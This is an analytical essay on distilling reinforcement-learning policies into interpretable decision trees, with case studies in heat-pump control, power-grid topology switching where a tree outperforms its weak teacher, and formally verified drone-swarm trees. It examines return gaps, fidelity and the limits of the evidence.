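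Like CART, the method never revises a poor first test. It also limits the number of tests but not the depth, so a tree it grows can have much longer branches than a full tree with the same number of leaves.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues trained the teacher and the trees on two months of data and evaluated them on 14 other days. They report that grown trees with enough tests came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size, and approached it faster as size increased. The condition "with enough tests" suggests that the smallest grown trees had no advantage. The study shows rewards only as box plots of daily averages, so it gives no numerical return gap for any tree size. Two weeks of weather in one simulated house is also a small sample. Because the reward adds discomfort to cost, a tree that matches the teacher's average could be saving money by letting the house get colder.

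*Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning in Hardware-Constrained Energy Management Systems* (Henrich, Blank and colleagues, 2026) cites work on a similar task in building energy, in which ensembles of distilled trees kept over 91% of the teacher's performance. Ensembles are harder to read than a single tree.

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) tested tree-based controllers on real home batteries and car chargers. A search algorithm had tried a million such controllers in a simulator, using three months of data, and kept the best. The trees were not distilled from a neural policy, so the experiment doesn't measure how much return is lost in distillation.

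### A power-grid tree that beat its teacher

In a substation, an operator can move a power line from one busbar (a shared conductor) to another, which changes how current flows through the grid. This can relieve an overloaded line without cutting off anyone's power. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a policy for this switching on a standard test grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions. They wanted a controller that engineers could inspect and that would run on modest hardware.

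Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities. The tree has depth 18 and 100 leaves. They consider it small enough to inspect directly, but its leaf count is three times the readable limit. They also fitted a random forest with 190,628 nodes.

| Policy | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Mean steps survived, of 6,048 | Episodes completed, of 100 |
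|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,821 | 1,627 | 1,584 | 3 |
| Teacher | 4,530 | 2,490 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Tree | 5,584 | 2,253 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 5,581 | 2,252 | 4,728 | 59 |

The return gap is −1,054 points, meaning the tree earned more than the teacher. On a scale where taking no action is 0 and the teacher is 1, the tree scores 1.39. The tree agreed with the teacher's most probable action in only 78.3% of stressed test states. The forest agreed in 63.3% and earned the same reward as the tree, which is another case where fidelity is a poor guide to return.

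The tree earned a higher reward, but its safety margin was smaller in at least one episode, when it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The saving in computing time is also doubtful. The total times work out to 3.0 milliseconds per step for the tree and 3.1 for the teacher. The times are close presumably because simulating the grid takes up most of each step.

### How a copy can do better than the original

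A lucky choice of test episodes is unlikely to explain the gain. With 100 episodes in each set of results, the standard error of the difference in mean reward is about 336 points if the two sets are independent, and the gain is about three times that. Luck in training could still explain it, because Dmitruka and Freivalds report only one teacher, and both students learned from it. A second training run might have produced a teacher that neither student could beat.

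This teacher was probably weak. It trained for only 200,000 steps, and Dmitruka and Freivalds say it may not be fully optimised. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) trained ordinary PPO networks on the same 14-substation environment, and these completed an average of 92.9% of held-out episodes over five training runs. The action set and training pipeline were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but 92.9% is well above both the teacher's 37% and the tree's 59%. Distillation improved a poor controller here, so the result doesn't indicate how much return would be lost by distilling a good one into a tree.

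Smoothing is a plausible explanation for how a tree can outperform the weak teacher it copies. At the end of training, the teacher's action probabilities had an entropy of about 1.4, which is as uncertain as an even choice among four actions. Suppose that in each of ten critical states the teacher picks the right action 60% of the time and a fatal one otherwise. Its probability of surviving all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. A tree fitted to many such choices takes the most common action in each leaf, so it can survive every time. Smoothing does harm where the teacher's most likely action is wrong, because the tree then makes that mistake every time.

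*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which distils policies into rule lists, separates the two effects. It compares the student with an "argmax teacher", which always takes the original teacher's most probable action. If the student disagrees with that action in a share ε of the states the argmax teacher visits, it loses at most

2 R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

points of return, where R_max is the largest reward for one step. A perfect copy therefore loses nothing relative to the argmax teacher. But the argmax teacher can earn more or less than the original, because the most probable action isn't always the most valuable one. (The bound itself is no help on the power grid. With γ = 0.99 and 21.7% disagreement, it allows a loss of 4,340 R_max, although no two policies can differ by more than 200 R_max.)

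Dmitruka and Freivalds do not report running the argmax teacher on the same 100 episodes, which would have tested the smoothing explanation. If the teacher also completed about 59 episodes, the gain would come from removing randomness and not from the tree. Experiments on three simulated robots in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) suggest that removing randomness can have a substantial effect. The more random noise a policy contained, the more its return differed from that of the same policy without noise.

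The choice of training states and the loss of rare actions may also have helped. The teacher used 149 different actions in the recorded states, while a tree with 100 leaves can use at most 100, and two actions dominated the data. In the printed top levels of the tree, one branch covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts action 147, which rearranges substation 8. (The drawing shows three levels of an 18-level tree, so deeper tests may divide this branch further.)

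The tree may mostly hold the grid in one good arrangement. The 2025 survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* explains that many grid actions set a substation to a fixed arrangement, so repeating such an action changes nothing. If action 147 is of this kind, the tree would rearrange substation 8 once and then mostly leave the grid alone, while the teacher would keep drawing other actions. A simple test would be to run a one-leaf tree that always chooses action 147.

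Grid controllers also commonly act only when a line's loading passes a threshold. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't state whether the same rule applied to the teacher and the students during testing, and a difference could produce a gain by itself. The study largely rules out luck in the test episodes, but not a weak teacher, smoothing, or a change in the actions or filter, and these remaining causes probably worked together.

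Students also beat their teachers in studies where randomness is a less likely cause. Henrich and colleagues distilled networks that control home batteries, training each student to match the teacher's exact output, with no random draws. The students improved on the teacher by up to 1%. Students of the same size as the teacher also improved, so a simpler model was not essential. They attribute the improvement to regularisation, because fitting a new model to the teacher's outputs can smooth out inconsistencies. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) describes earlier Atari work in which a student network with 7% of the teacher's parameters did at least as well as the teacher. Neither result involves trees, and a 1% improvement is far smaller than the 23% on the power grid.

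### Drone trees that only software can read

Farooq and Iqbal built their trees for formal verification. In their main experiment, five drones on a 20 × 20 grid have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets, coordinating through a set of 128 possible messages. Each agent has its own tree, as in MAVIPER, but these trees also use the messages as variables.

Adding hand-designed variables raised fidelity more than adding depth did. With only the 14 raw observations, trees of depth 15 agreed with the networks in 78.2% of held-out states. Adding variables such as the distance to the nearest target raised this to 97.9%. With these variables, deepening the trees from 10 to 15 levels raised fidelity from 91.2% to 97.9%, and going to 20 levels added only 0.4 points. Those last five levels more than doubled the number of tests and made verification 71% slower, but the trees satisfied the same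 number of properties.

Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability that a system satisfies a stated property. Modelling all the drones together would produce too many combinations of states, so they used PRISM to analyse the drones in pairs. For each of the ten pairs, PRISM calculated the probability that the two drones would collide while the others moved according to statistics from simulated runs. The sum of the ten probabilities is an upper limit on the probability of any collision, if the statistics are accurate.

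This sum was 0.3%, below their 1% limit. The model met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five about safety. It failed the property on role specialisation and the one on capturing all three targets, which it did with a probability of 43.8% when 50% was required. The original networks captured all three in 48.2% of simulated episodes, so the loss was 4.4 percentage points. The paper also gives the networks a task success rate of 73.8% and doesn't explain why this differs from the 48.2%. It reports no return for the trees.

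A fidelity of 97.9% means that the trees disagreed with the networks about four times per drone in a full episode of 200 steps. Of these disagreements, 68% occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. This helps explain why the trees lost some task performance but remained almost as safe as the networks.

The proof applies to the PRISM model, not to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound for the networks by multiplying the disagreement rate by the number of steps and adding the tree's collision probability. The bound is 4.2, which they acknowledge is useless for a probability. In a related calculation for seven drones, they estimate that errors in the movement statistics could add up to 1.68 percentage points over the 21 pairs, and mistakenly state that the total would still be well below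 the 1% limit. An error of that size would exceed the limit by itself.

Verifying the five-drone team took 52 minutes in total. A person who spent ten seconds on each test would need five hours to read one depth-15 tree and 25 hours to read all five, before considering how the drones interact. Farooq and Iqbal don't expect people to read whole trees. For human auditors, they suggest extracting parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to leaves with a high risk of collision. A part that small is roughly one path through a depth-15 tree. It can show why a drone makes a particular dangerous move, but the claim that such moves are rare still depends on the solver.

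### What single applications can and cannot show

In applications, people care about things that a benchmark score omits. A grid engineer cares about a line at 120% of its limit even if the episode continues, and a resident cares whether a saving comes from a colder house. The variables also tend to have plain meanings, so an engineer can recognise risks in how a tree uses them. The power-grid tree relies mostly on which busbar each element is connected to, while its teacher relies mostly on line loading. Dmitruka and Freivalds see a risk in this, because the same connections may need a different response when the electrical conditions change.

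The three studies provide weak evidence about the size of the return gap. Each covers one task. The heat-pump and power-grid papers each describe one teacher. The drone study repeated its experiments with five random seeds, but it measured fidelity and properties instead of return. Rewards also can't be pooled across studies, because researchers design their own. The grid survey recommends comparing survival times for this reason. It also recommends a greedy baseline, which simulates the available actions one step ahead and takes the best. Dmitruka and Freivalds compared their tree only with its teacher, the forest and a policy that takes no action, so we don't know whether distillation beat the simpler greedy method.

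Published applications probably also overstate how well distillation works. A team whose tree performs poorly has less reason to publish than one whose tree beats the teacher, and each of these three papers promotes its authors' own method. The papers show that distillation can succeed in a particular simulator, but the number of failed attempts is unknown.
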